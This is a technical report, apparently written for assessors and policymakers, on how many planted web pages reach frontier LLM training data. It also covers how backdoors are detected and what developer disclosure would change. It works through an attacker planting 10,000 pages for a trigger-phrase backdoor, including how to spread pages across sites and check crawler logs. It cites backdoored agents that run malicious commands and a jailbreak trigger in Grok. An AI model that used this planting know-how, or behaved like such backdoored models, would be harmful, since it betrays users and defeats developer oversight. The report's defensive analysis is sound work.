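| Common Crawl, August 2026 release | 2.14 billion pages | Crawled 7–20 August 2026 | No quality filter | By web address, through a public index |
| FineWeb | More than 170 billion tokens from a single Common Crawl release | Crawls up to June 2025 | English only; rules and duplicate removal | Download it; each document has its address and crawl date |
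| Olmo 3's training mix | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages up to the end of 2024 | Rules, duplicate removal and quality scores; best pages repeated | Download it, or trace a model's output with OlmoTrace |
| Apertus corpus | About 15 trillion tokens | First models released in 2025 | Varies by dataset; excludes sites that block AI crawlers | Download the datasets that the developers name |

Common Crawl is the best guide to c, the chance that a crawler fetches a page. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the release covers 33.1 million registered domains, and about a third of its addresses had not appeared in any earlier release. Common Crawl's map of links between sites from June to August 2026, announced on its blog, includes 119.7 million domains. The August release therefore has at least one page from roughly 28% of the domains the crawler had come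 across. A new site with few links to it would probably have a below-average chance of being crawled.

Common Crawl's staff say that working out how many of a single site's pages they have crawled is more complicated than people expect. The average domain in the August release has about 65 pages, so an attacker who puts thousands of pages on one unknown site shouldn't expect a single crawl to collect them all. The estimate also depends on the release. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) gives 2.61 billion pages from 38.5 million domains, about a fifth more pages than in the following August.

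Anyone can query the archive's index of web addresses. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to the April 2026 release, shows how to count the captured pages for every domain and find the stored text of any of those pages. This works well for checking a suspicious website but not for finding a planted comment, because the comment is on someone else's site and the index doesn't cover the words on the page.

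FineWeb is more useful for estimating k because it shows which pages passed a standard set of filters. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared FineWeb's data from a 2020 crawl and a 2025 crawl, each with more than 170 billion tokens. The two crawls that Zhang and colleagues searched for planted pages each contributed about 220 million documents to FineWeb. Common Crawl's releases in the second half of 2025 mostly had between 2.2 and 2.6 billion pages, so around 9% of pages seem to reach FineWeb, close to the 8.7% that Zhang and colleagues got when they ran FineWeb's filters themselves.

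Of the four corpora, only Olmo 3's allows r to be measured directly, because Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best pages and published the result. An assessor has to search the training mix, though, rather than the earlier pool. Free2AITools' *Dolma3 Pool*, a copy of a dataset description, includes a notice that the pool predates the repetition and mixing. A planted page might appear once in the pool and seven times in the mix, or be missing from the mix altogether. The Olmo 3 models also work with OlmoTrace, which links a model's output to matching passages in the training data.

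The filtered corpora's dates limit what they can show. The Pravda network's presence in Common Crawl grew about a thousandfold in the year to November 2025. Someone who searched Olmo 3's corpus for the Pravda network's articles and applied the result to a model trained on pages from 2026 could be wrong by a similar factor. A sensible approach is to take c from a release close to the model's cut-off date and k from an older filtered corpus, since filtering methods change more slowly than propaganda campaigns.

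### How a hidden corpus may differ

A frontier developer's filters might be much stricter or looser than FineWeb's. In Zhang and colleagues' three well-documented public pipelines, the share of ordinary pages that survive filtering ranges from 0.2% to 15.3%, a 75-fold difference. There is no reason to think that private pipelines all fall inside that range.

Private crawlers also collect different pages from Common Crawl. They may run scripts, return to some sites more often, or skip sites that Common Crawl visits. Graf and colleagues list scope, frequency and filtering as possible differences, and treat their own result as an estimate for one open pipeline. Publishers also give crawlers different access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, because of licensing agreements, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others.

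Licensed and purchased text affects the poison rate more than the poison count. If a company adds a trillion tokens from newspaper archives, the planted pages become a smaller share of the corpus, but their number stays the same. Because a simple backdoor seems to depend on the count, buying clean text may give little protection against it. The purchase could add planted text if the seller runs a forum where anyone can post.

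Synthetic text is harder to allow for because it can destroy planted text or multiply it. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite pages containing a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%, and the backdoor doesn't work without its trigger. A planted opinion is less vulnerable to rewriting. If a developer generates ten versions of a page, a false claim about bicycle pumps could enter the corpus ten times in different words, and a search for the original sentence would miss some of them.

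### How blocking changes what remains

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to list which crawlers may visit which parts of their site. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed these rules. A developer that respects these files trains on a somewhat different set of web pages each year.

Websites began restricting AI crawlers more widely in mid-2023, when OpenAI announced that GPTBot would follow robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the restrictions on the sites behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler supplied about 1% of the tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites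 in that group it reached nearly 45%.

Those restrictions didn't affect every developer equally. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. An estimate based on Common Crawl would therefore have included a good deal of text that GPTBot could no longer collect. These figures are more than two years old and mainly useful as history.

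Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures come from August and September 2025 and cover the million most-visited websites. Of these, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.1% blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. The two studies can't be combined into one trend because Longpre and colleagues counted tokens, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted websites.

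Reliable news sites are much more likely to block crawlers than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 3,668 news outlets and found that 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. In FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 crawl to 0.26% in the 2025 crawl, though the researchers don't claim that blocking caused the fall. Quality rose by another measure, as the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational went from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

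An attacker has no reason to block crawlers, so planted text remains available when other sites block them. If a tenth of the clean text disappears from a crawl, the number of planted pages stays the same and their share of the corpus rises by only about 11%. The effect could be much larger for a single news story. If reliable outlets had supplied nearly everything written about it and 55% of that text disappeared, the planted share of text about the story would more than double. Blocking therefore matters more for planted opinions and false claims than for backdoors with an unusual trigger.

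Blocking crawlers can also reduce exposure. Longpre and colleagues found that news sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the restrictions, and they expected crawls to shift towards the websites of organisations and shops. Forums are among the easiest places for a stranger to plant text, so a developer that can't crawl them faces somewhat less risk.

Text collected before a site began blocking crawlers may still be used for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that more than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb's educational subset came from domains that now block Common Crawl. The Apertus developers applied sites' current restrictions to old crawls, but a company that kept its old copies would have a corpus more like FineWeb's. The public summaries rarely make clear which approach a company took.

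### An illustrative case of 10,000 pages

Suppose an attacker publishes 10,000 pages to plant the "seven copper herons" backdoor. If 0.5% of the pages enter the corpus, the expected number of poisoned pages in it is 50. At 2.5% it is 250, and at 10% it is 1,000. These inclusion rates are illustrative, not estimates for any particular model.

In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a simple backdoor, but 250 succeeded. By that standard, the attacker probably fails at the lowest inclusion rate, is on the borderline at the middle one, and has four times as many documents as needed at the highest. The attack is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on the inclusion rate, which nobody outside the company can observe.

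Public data can't rule out any of the three rates. Only 28.1% of Zhang and colleagues' raw pages were in English, and the three text pipelines keep almost only English pages. The survival rates for an English page would therefore be about 0.7% with the strictest pipeline, 31% with FineWeb's and 54% with the loosest. Multiplying these by a 28% chance of capture gives inclusion rates of roughly 0.2%, 9% and 15%. These estimates are still simplified, because the 28% capture figure is the share of domains with at least one captured page, and a crawler may take only some of a site's pages. Later crawls would give the missing pages further chances of capture.

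The expected count also doesn't show how the pages are distributed across domains. If each page independently had a 2.5% chance of entering the corpus, the total would almost certainly fall between about 220 and 280. But pages on one domain tend to enter or drop out together, since they share a robots.txt file, a layout and a blocklist status. The table shows the chance of getting at least 250 pages into the corpus under three assumptions. In the last two columns, either all of a site's pages enter or none do.

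| Inclusion rate | Expected count | Every page independent | 100 sites with 100 pages each | One site with 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | Almost 0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 2.5% | 250 | 51% | 46% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 10% |

If all 10,000 pages are on one site, the attacker usually gets none of them into the corpus and occasionally gets them all in. An assessor who treated the pages as independent would be far too confident, and at the highest rate would mistake a 10% chance for a near certainty. Spreading the pages over 100 sites makes the attack more reliable at that rate but takes more work.

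Real sites fall between independence and all-or-nothing, but the evidence suggests strong clustering. Of the eight trap and poison addresses that Zhang and colleagues checked, five had no trap or poison text in Common Crawl for reasons that applied to the whole site, such as a block on AI crawlers or text that appeared only after a script ran. Two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, a crawler trap, supplied 4,353 documents, or 88.5% of all such material the researchers found in the archive.

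Filtering is just as uneven. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the archived pages from one blogger's trap and 3.0% of those from another, Nepenthes, so an average would describe neither site. It is better to estimate the chance for each site, work out how many pages it would contribute, and report the chance of passing the threshold alongside the expected count.

### Where estimates go wrong

The easiest mistake is to treat the stand-in as the real corpus. Graf and colleagues' 0.13% figure is for comments passing from Common Crawl through Olmo 3's filters, and it would be wrong to report it as the share of GPT-6 Astra's training pages that strangers can poison. A reader can check for this error by replacing the model's name with a competitor's. If none of the numbers has to change, the estimate describes the open corpus and contains nothing specific to the model.

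Size bands cause a different problem because they are too broad to give an exact poison rate. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, the independent dataset of public summaries, puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the band above 10 trillion tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4 models in the band below it. The dataset ranks the bands 1, 2 and 3, with an instruction not to add the ranks. One corpus in the top band could be several times the size of another. In the middle band, a million planted tokens could make up between 0.00001% and 0.1% of the corpus. An exact poison rate for a company that published only a band suggests that someone picked a point within it. A sound calculation would give an upper limit on the rate for the top band, and both upper and lower limits for the middle one.

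A company that doesn't mention forums may have excluded them or may have trained on thousands of them, and the same dataset marks such fields as blank because the summary omits them. An empty field should widen the estimated range without moving its middle. If the developer was clearly required to fill in the field, the omission may be evidence about its compliance with the law, but it still isn't evidence about the corpus.

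Finally, the calculation gives a number of documents. Any conclusion about harm, such as deceived users or hijacked computers, needs further evidence about what those documents do to a model. A report that infers damage from pages in Common Crawl, without naming a planted behaviour or a test of it, lacks that evidence. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, planted comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, far more than most outsiders could hope to plant. They raised the model's preference for the favoured companies by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning, and by 2.6 points after fine-tuning on clean data.

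## What tests of the model can show

An assessor who can't search a model's corpus can still test the model for evidence that it trained on a particular text, or for a planted behaviour. How much these tests reveal depends on the assessor's access. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama and examine its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With GPT-6 Astra or Claude, outsiders can only send text to the company's servers and read what comes back, which on some interfaces includes token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is. No test that works through a company's interface alone can rule out a backdoor.

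### Membership inference

Suppose an assessor finds 300 web pages praising the Halden pump and wants to know whether a particular model trained on them. Membership inference is a way to estimate this from how well the model predicts the text. Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than other text. But a page may also be easy to predict because it is full of stock phrases, so a good score is evidence of training only when there is something to compare it with.

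The strongest methods for testing whether a model was trained on a particular page use reference models. Researchers train many models of the same design as the target, each on a different random half of a large pool of similar text. For any page in the pool, about half of the reference models have trained on it and half haven't. The researchers then check which group's predictions on that page are closer to the target's predictions. To do this, they need token probabilities from the target and enough knowledge of its design and training data to build the reference models.

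Early studies mostly skipped reference models because training them takes a lot of computing power. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes tests without them as often no better than guessing, citing *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) among other work. Some studies had reported much better results, but they compared text from before a model's cut-off date with text from after it, and a test can tell these apart by detecting newer topics and wording. An assessor who compared Halden pages from 2024 with other pump reviews from 2026 would make the same mistake.

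Hayes and colleagues examined whether the weak results were due to using methods that need little compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each test. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test). For models trained once on a standard amount of text for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, so it is hard to predict the AUC for a frontier model from these results.

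Repetition made detection easier. When the team trained a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Text used late in training also tended to be easier to detect. A planted page that the developer repeated or used again in midtraining, because a quality filter rated it highly, would therefore be easier to detect with this test than an ordinary page.

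An AUC of 0.7 is too low to support a claim about any single page. Given one page the model trained on and one it didn't, the test would rank them the wrong way round about three times in ten. Small differences could add up over 300 pages, but only if the assessor could compare them with similar pages that the model definitely hadn't trained on. Such a set rarely exists for pages that a stranger planted. An outsider also couldn't afford to train even one reference model the size of a frontier model.

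### Marked texts and crawler logs

A website owner who plans ahead can create the missing comparison set. The owner writes 1,000 sentences of the same form, such as departure times for an imaginary ferry with randomly generated numbers, then publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, the owner measures how well it predicts each sentence. If the model never trained on the published sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it predicts that sentence best. The owner doesn't need reference models, because the published sentence was chosen at random.

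Computing the full ranking requires token probabilities. Through an ordinary interface, the owner can only ask the model to complete the published sentence, and the model may well fail to do so even if it was trained on that sentence. The mark probably also has to appear on many pages to leave a measurable trace, and those pages must differ enough that they aren't removed as duplicates.

An assessor could also measure exposure by posting harmless marked sentences where an attacker would plant text, such as comment sections and new websites. The assessor would need the site owners' permission and would use a different set of sentences for each kind of place. Clear evidence that a model had trained on the sentences posted as comments would show that strangers' comments had reached its training data, which a stand-in corpus can't show. The method is slow because the assessor has to wait for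 a model trained on newer pages, and it can't detect text that someone else has already planted. If the test finds no trace of the marked sentences, a filter may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them without retaining enough to measure.

Server logs give quicker but weaker evidence. A web server records the time of each request, the page requested, the network address it came from and the name the program gave. The site's owner can search these records for GPTBot, ClaudeBot or Common Crawl's crawler. Because any program can use the name GPTBot, the owner should also compare the network address with any addresses the company publishes for its crawler. Which crawler visited also matters, because OpenAI uses one to gather training pages and others for live search.

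A confirmed visit shows that the crawler requested the page, and the log usually also shows whether the server sent the page or an error message. The log can't show whether the page got through the developer's filters. A lack of visits doesn't rule out that the developer has the page, since it may have come from an archive, a supplier or a copy on another site.

Web server logs are more useful to an attacker than to an outside assessor. Someone who publishes poisoned pages on their own site can check the logs to see which crawlers collect them, and publish more if none do. An assessor can't see those logs and would need other site owners to cooperate.

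### Getting a model to reproduce its training text

Writing out a long passage word for word is much stronger evidence that a model trained on it than a slight difference in predictability. In the standard extraction test, researchers give the model the first half of a 100-token passage and check whether it continues with exactly the second half. This test works poorly on commercial chatbots, which are trained to answer questions rather than continue a text and often have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted material.

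Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that extraction can still work on commercial models. In August and September 2025 they gave four models the opening words of well-known books and asked them to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. They had to get around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1, but not by Gemini or Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

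None of the researchers had seen the companies' training data. They argue that a model can't produce hundreds of words of a particular book by coincidence, so it must have memorised them from its training data. This conclusion applies only to the passages they recovered, and it doesn't identify the source. A passage of Harry Potter could have come from a pirated copy of the book or from a fan's website.

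Most planted pages would be much harder to recover than these books. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that earlier research had found heavily memorised by an open Meta model, Llama 3.1 70B. Even so, most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. The Halden pages would have far fewer copies online than a famous novel. If the attacker had worded each page differently, the model might have no single passage to memorise.

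Extracting a passage from the model with live search switched off is close to proof that the passage was in the training data, but a failed attempt is almost no evidence that it was absent. DFRLab's tests for Russian propaganda recovered one much-copied article and nothing from another campaign's site, which may still have been in the training data. An assessor who has token probabilities should still try membership inference on text that can't be extracted. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two methods' success on individual texts, which suggests that they detect different traces of training.

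### What a tokenizer reveals

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate their bills. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a vocabulary and an ordered list of merges.

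The order depends on the mix of text in the sample. In the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break. That combination is common in computer code and rare in prose. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to calculate the mix from such clues. They collected samples of each category of text and used the fact that every merge must have been the most frequent pair at its step:

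Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of category i, cᵢ(m) is how often the chosen pair m occurs in the sample of that category, and cᵢ(p) is the same count for any other pair p.

An invented example with two categories shows how this narrows down the shares. Suppose "t" and "h" occur together 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in code, while two spaces in a row occur 2 times in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, then 30α + 5(1 − α) must be at least 2α + 40(1 − α), where α is the share of English. English must therefore make up at least 56% of the sample. Each later merge adds more limits. A computer then finds the shares that best fit all of them, allowing for some error because the counts come from other text samples, not the developer's data.

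Hayase and colleagues tested their method on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of text. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English source, such as books, web pages and academic papers. They then estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used to train an early Claude tokenizer was code.

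These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's corpus. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer were copied from the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so they provide no information about Meta's data. Companies also keep tokenizers for years. The model card for *gpt-oss*, two open-weight OpenAI models from 2025, describes their tokenizer as an extension of the one used for GPT-4o.

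For poisoning, the method can at best roughly estimate how much of a corpus came from the open web. An error of 1.3 percentage points is more than 2,000 times the smallest poison rate that affected Hu and colleagues' largest model. This source of information may also disappear. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) found that a tokenizer can work without its merge list, so a company could publish only the vocabulary, which reveals less.

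*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, got more specific information by combining the tokenizer with the published weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI had described these models' training data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. A model's weights include a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The analyst looked for Chinese tokens whose embeddings had unusually large values and found that many were phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5, whose weights are private, has the same tokens, so the analyst asked both GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models to translate them. The models translated some correctly and failed on others.

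A model receives such a phrase as a single unit and can't read the characters inside it, so a correct translation is good evidence that the phrase occurred in its training data. A commenter's objection that the size of an embedding depends on several factors doesn't affect the translation test. The phrases may not have come from the websites themselves, though, because the analyst noted that code repositories contain lists of such phrases for use in blocking them. The technique also works only for strings that are single tokens, so an assessor couldn't use it to test for "Seven copper herons", which is several tokens.

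### Why ordinary evaluations miss a backdoor

To learn whether planted text has changed a model, an assessor has to examine its behaviour, but a backdoored model behaves normally nearly all the time.

Hu and colleagues compared clean models with agents they had trained to run an attacker's command. After pretraining, their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all post-training, the models poisoned with prose statements chose the correct first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. The poisoned models got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

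Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command. On a public set of ordinary command-line requests, they produced it in 0.0% of samples at every model size and stage of post-training. When the team removed only the trigger from its own test tasks, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, or about one in 1,700. The clean models never produced it, with or without the trigger.

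An assessor has no realistic chance of guessing the trigger without some clue. If the assessor knew only that it was three common English words and drew them from a list of 20,000, there would be 8 trillion combinations, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 250 years. Triggers made of ordinary text are easier to hit by accident. For example, a company that tested an agent on a realistic copy of its own computers might well include a file path containing the company's name, which is the kind of trigger that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

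An assessor can look for a planted preference using only a model's interface, because there is no trigger to guess. They could ask several models for advice on bicycle pumps in hundreds of different ways and count how often each pump is recommended. If one model recommended the Halden 30% of the time and the others 2%, something in its training probably favoured the brand. The count couldn't show whether an attacker was responsible, and the assessor would have to think of asking about pumps.

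### Recovering an unknown trigger

An assessor with access to the model's weights can search for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested method. The paper reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and that a trigger has visible effects inside the model.

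Their scanner works in four steps. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different settings. Memorised training examples, including poisoned ones, often come out. The scanner then looks for fragments that keep recurring in this text. It places each fragment in front of a few simple questions and calculates a score:

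L = γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div

L_attn measures how strongly the model connects the question to the fragment. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. L_div is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely. The Greek letters are the weights of the three terms. Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring fragments and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

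The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model produce a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still have about a one in four chance of raising none in a sample that small.

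The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the last step used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Someone scanning for an unknown behaviour would have to choose a measure, and with the wrong one could find the right trigger but miss its effect.

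The biggest gap in the evidence on pretraining poisoning is that the team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, as did the creators of the two models it downloaded. In fine-tuning, the poisoned examples are among the last things a model trains on and make up a good part of the data. An outsider's 250 web pages would be scattered through trillions of tokens, with further training afterwards, so the model may not memorise them well enough to reproduce them. The model also may not reproduce pages written as ordinary prose when the scanner prompts it with the start of a chat message.

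Long clean training could cause another problem for the scanner, which works better when a backdoor also responds to phrases that resemble its trigger. Souly and colleagues found that such training made a backdoor respond to these phrases less often. The natural next step is to test the scanner on models with backdoors from pretraining. Hu and colleagues have published their code, so another team could build such models.

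Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner can't check a model that is only available through an interface, works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and is not a "silver bullet". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

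One later experiment supports that concern. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used a single setting and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but it shows that a model may rarely reveal a trigger that is a theme rather than a fixed phrase.

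### Reading the weights and watching the model run

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the model. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When an attacker altered the training to avoid the part of the model that the scanner examined, the scanner found none of the 16 backdoors.

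That failure matters to someone who downloads a model from a stranger, since the stranger may have controlled its training. It is less worrying here because an outsider who only publishes web pages can't decide which parts of a model the developer trains. But these backdoors also came from fine-tuning, so the 14 out of 14 result may not carry over to pretraining.

A different approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while people use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a 2024 experiment in which simple classifiers called probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers had not used the trigger or the harmful behaviour to train the probes. A probe can catch a backdoor only when its trigger appears in use, so whoever runs the model has to install the probe.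 The experiment used deliberately backdoored models, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may not carry over to another model family or to a backdoor designed to evade the probe.

Researchers can study how a trigger works once it has been found. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which known triggers switched the response from English to French or German. The team separated the models' internal activity into components. Some were almost perfect indicators of a triggered prompt but didn't necessarily control the response. Removing certain others suppressed the change of language. A developer might use this method to disable a known backdoor, but it requires the trigger, which an assessor would still have to find.

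### What a clean result is worth

A test that finds no malicious behavior is evidence only about the conditions tested. If a model answers 30,000 ordinary requests without producing a malicious command, it very likely produces one in fewer than 0.01% of such requests. It could still produce one every time a request contains an unknown trigger. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger either.

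The value of a clean scan depends on how often the scanner detects the kind of backdoor being looked for. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor. If a scanner detects 88% of backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If it detects only 10% of those planted through pretraining, the chance falls only to 0.9%. Nobody has published a detection rate for backdoors planted in a frontier model's pretraining data, so an assessor can't tell which rate is more realistic.

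Outsiders can't run the scan on GPT-6 Astra or other closed models. A developer could run it and publish the result, along with the scanner's detection rate on backdoors that the developer had planted in test models through pretraining. The table lists the minimum access each method needs and what conclusions its results can support.

| Method | Least access needed | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
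|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler logs | The website's records; no access to the model | A crawler requested the page | That crawler didn't take it from this site |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and reference models | The model may have trained on the text | Very little about a single page |
| Marked texts | Token probabilities; an interface if the model can recite the mark | Text from that site reached training | Little, since a filter or weak memory could explain it |
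| Extraction | Interface | The model trained on that passage, from some source | Almost nothing |
| Tokenizer analysis | Tokenizer file with its merge list | Rough shares of languages, code and sources in the tokenizer's data | Nothing about individual pages |
| Embedding analysis | Weights; an interface for related models | A particular phrase occurred in training | Little about pages containing the phrase |
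| Ordinary evaluation | Interface | The model has a fault or preference of unknown cause | It behaves normally on similar requests |
| Trigger scanning | Weights | A working trigger exists | A backdoor like those in the scanner's tests is less likely |
| Probes during use | Weights, while the model runs | An input may have set off a hidden behaviour | The probe found no sign of a trigger in the inputs so far |

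## What to ask the developer for, and whether disclosure would lower the risk

The most useful thing an assessor can request from a developer is a measured pass rate, which is the share of harmless test pages that get through the developer's filters and into its corpus. That number would narrow an estimate of exposure more than a list of websites would, and competitors and attackers would learn less from it. Disclosure lowers the risk only if someone uses the information to find planted text, improve the filters or choose a different model.

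### What each disclosure would settle

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish documents that describe a dataset from access to the data. Access can mean finding out whether a specific text is in the dataset, seeing a sample, or seeing everything. They argue that transparency laws often require too little disclosure to achieve their own aims. For example, people who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal information need a search of the dataset, but current laws only require developers to describe it.

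Poisoning has the same problem. The table ranks six disclosures from least to most useful for estimating exposure.

| Disclosure | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Source categories | Whether the developer used the open web | Which sites, and how much text from each |
| Crawl releases and dates | Whether a known page could have come from Common Crawl, and how late an attacker could act | Pages from private crawlers; what the filters removed |
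| Domains with token shares | How much text came from sites where strangers can post | Which pages on those sites, and who wrote them |
| Filter rules and measured pass rates | The chance that a planted page enters the corpus once a crawler has fetched it | Whether a crawler would fetch it; whether anyone has planted anything |
| Search service | Whether a known text is in the corpus, and how often | Text that nobody thinks to look for |
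| Full release | Anything a program can count in the corpus | Which documents are malicious, and what they did to the model |

Disclosing source categories barely changes the risk estimate. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes a Google document that lists "publicly available datasets that are readily downloadable", crawler data, licensed data and user data. Most large developers could publish the same list.

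The share of training tokens from each domain is more useful than a list of Common Crawl releases because it also covers pages collected by the developer's own crawler. The developer should measure these shares after filtering, since a site can supply millions of raw pages but almost no training text. It could also give the combined share of sites too small to list.

Knowing the developer's pass rates would reduce the uncertainty in the least certain part of the calculation. In the example of 10,000 English pages, estimates based on the public pipelines ranged from about 20 to 1,500 pages in the corpus. If a developer reported that 5% of English test pages passed its filters, the estimate would be about 140 pages, and most of the remaining uncertainty would be about crawling.

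The test takes little compute because it doesn't involve training a model. The developer would write several hundred test pages, add them to a copy of its raw crawl, run the usual filters and count how many pages passed. It would also report how many times the final mixture repeats each page that passed. Whole pages, comments and code need separate results because they passed public filters at very different rates.

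A search service would replace the estimate with a count, at least for text that someone already suspects. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories that it trained on. That would be a real case of deliberate poisoning. But in an earlier blog post, Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. The post described a different case, in which typing "!Pliny" made xAI's Grok 4 drop its safeguards. Banerjee called that backdoor unintentional and blamed it on the many jailbreak prompts Pliny had openly posted on X.

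Outsiders can't check either account, because neither company lets them search its training corpus. A search could show whether the corpus contained Pliny's text and how many times. Proving that the text caused the behaviour would take further experiments, and the models might also have found it through live search.

### What outside inspection can find

Even if a developer released its full training corpus, no one could read all of it. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's training mixture. Sampling wouldn't help much either. If 250 of the mixture's 3.15 billion web documents were planted, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including one.

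Inspection works when the inspector knows what to look for. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links, included links to child abuse images. He compared images from the list with databases of known abuse material and found more than 3,000 suspected cases. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline and released a cleaned version the following year.

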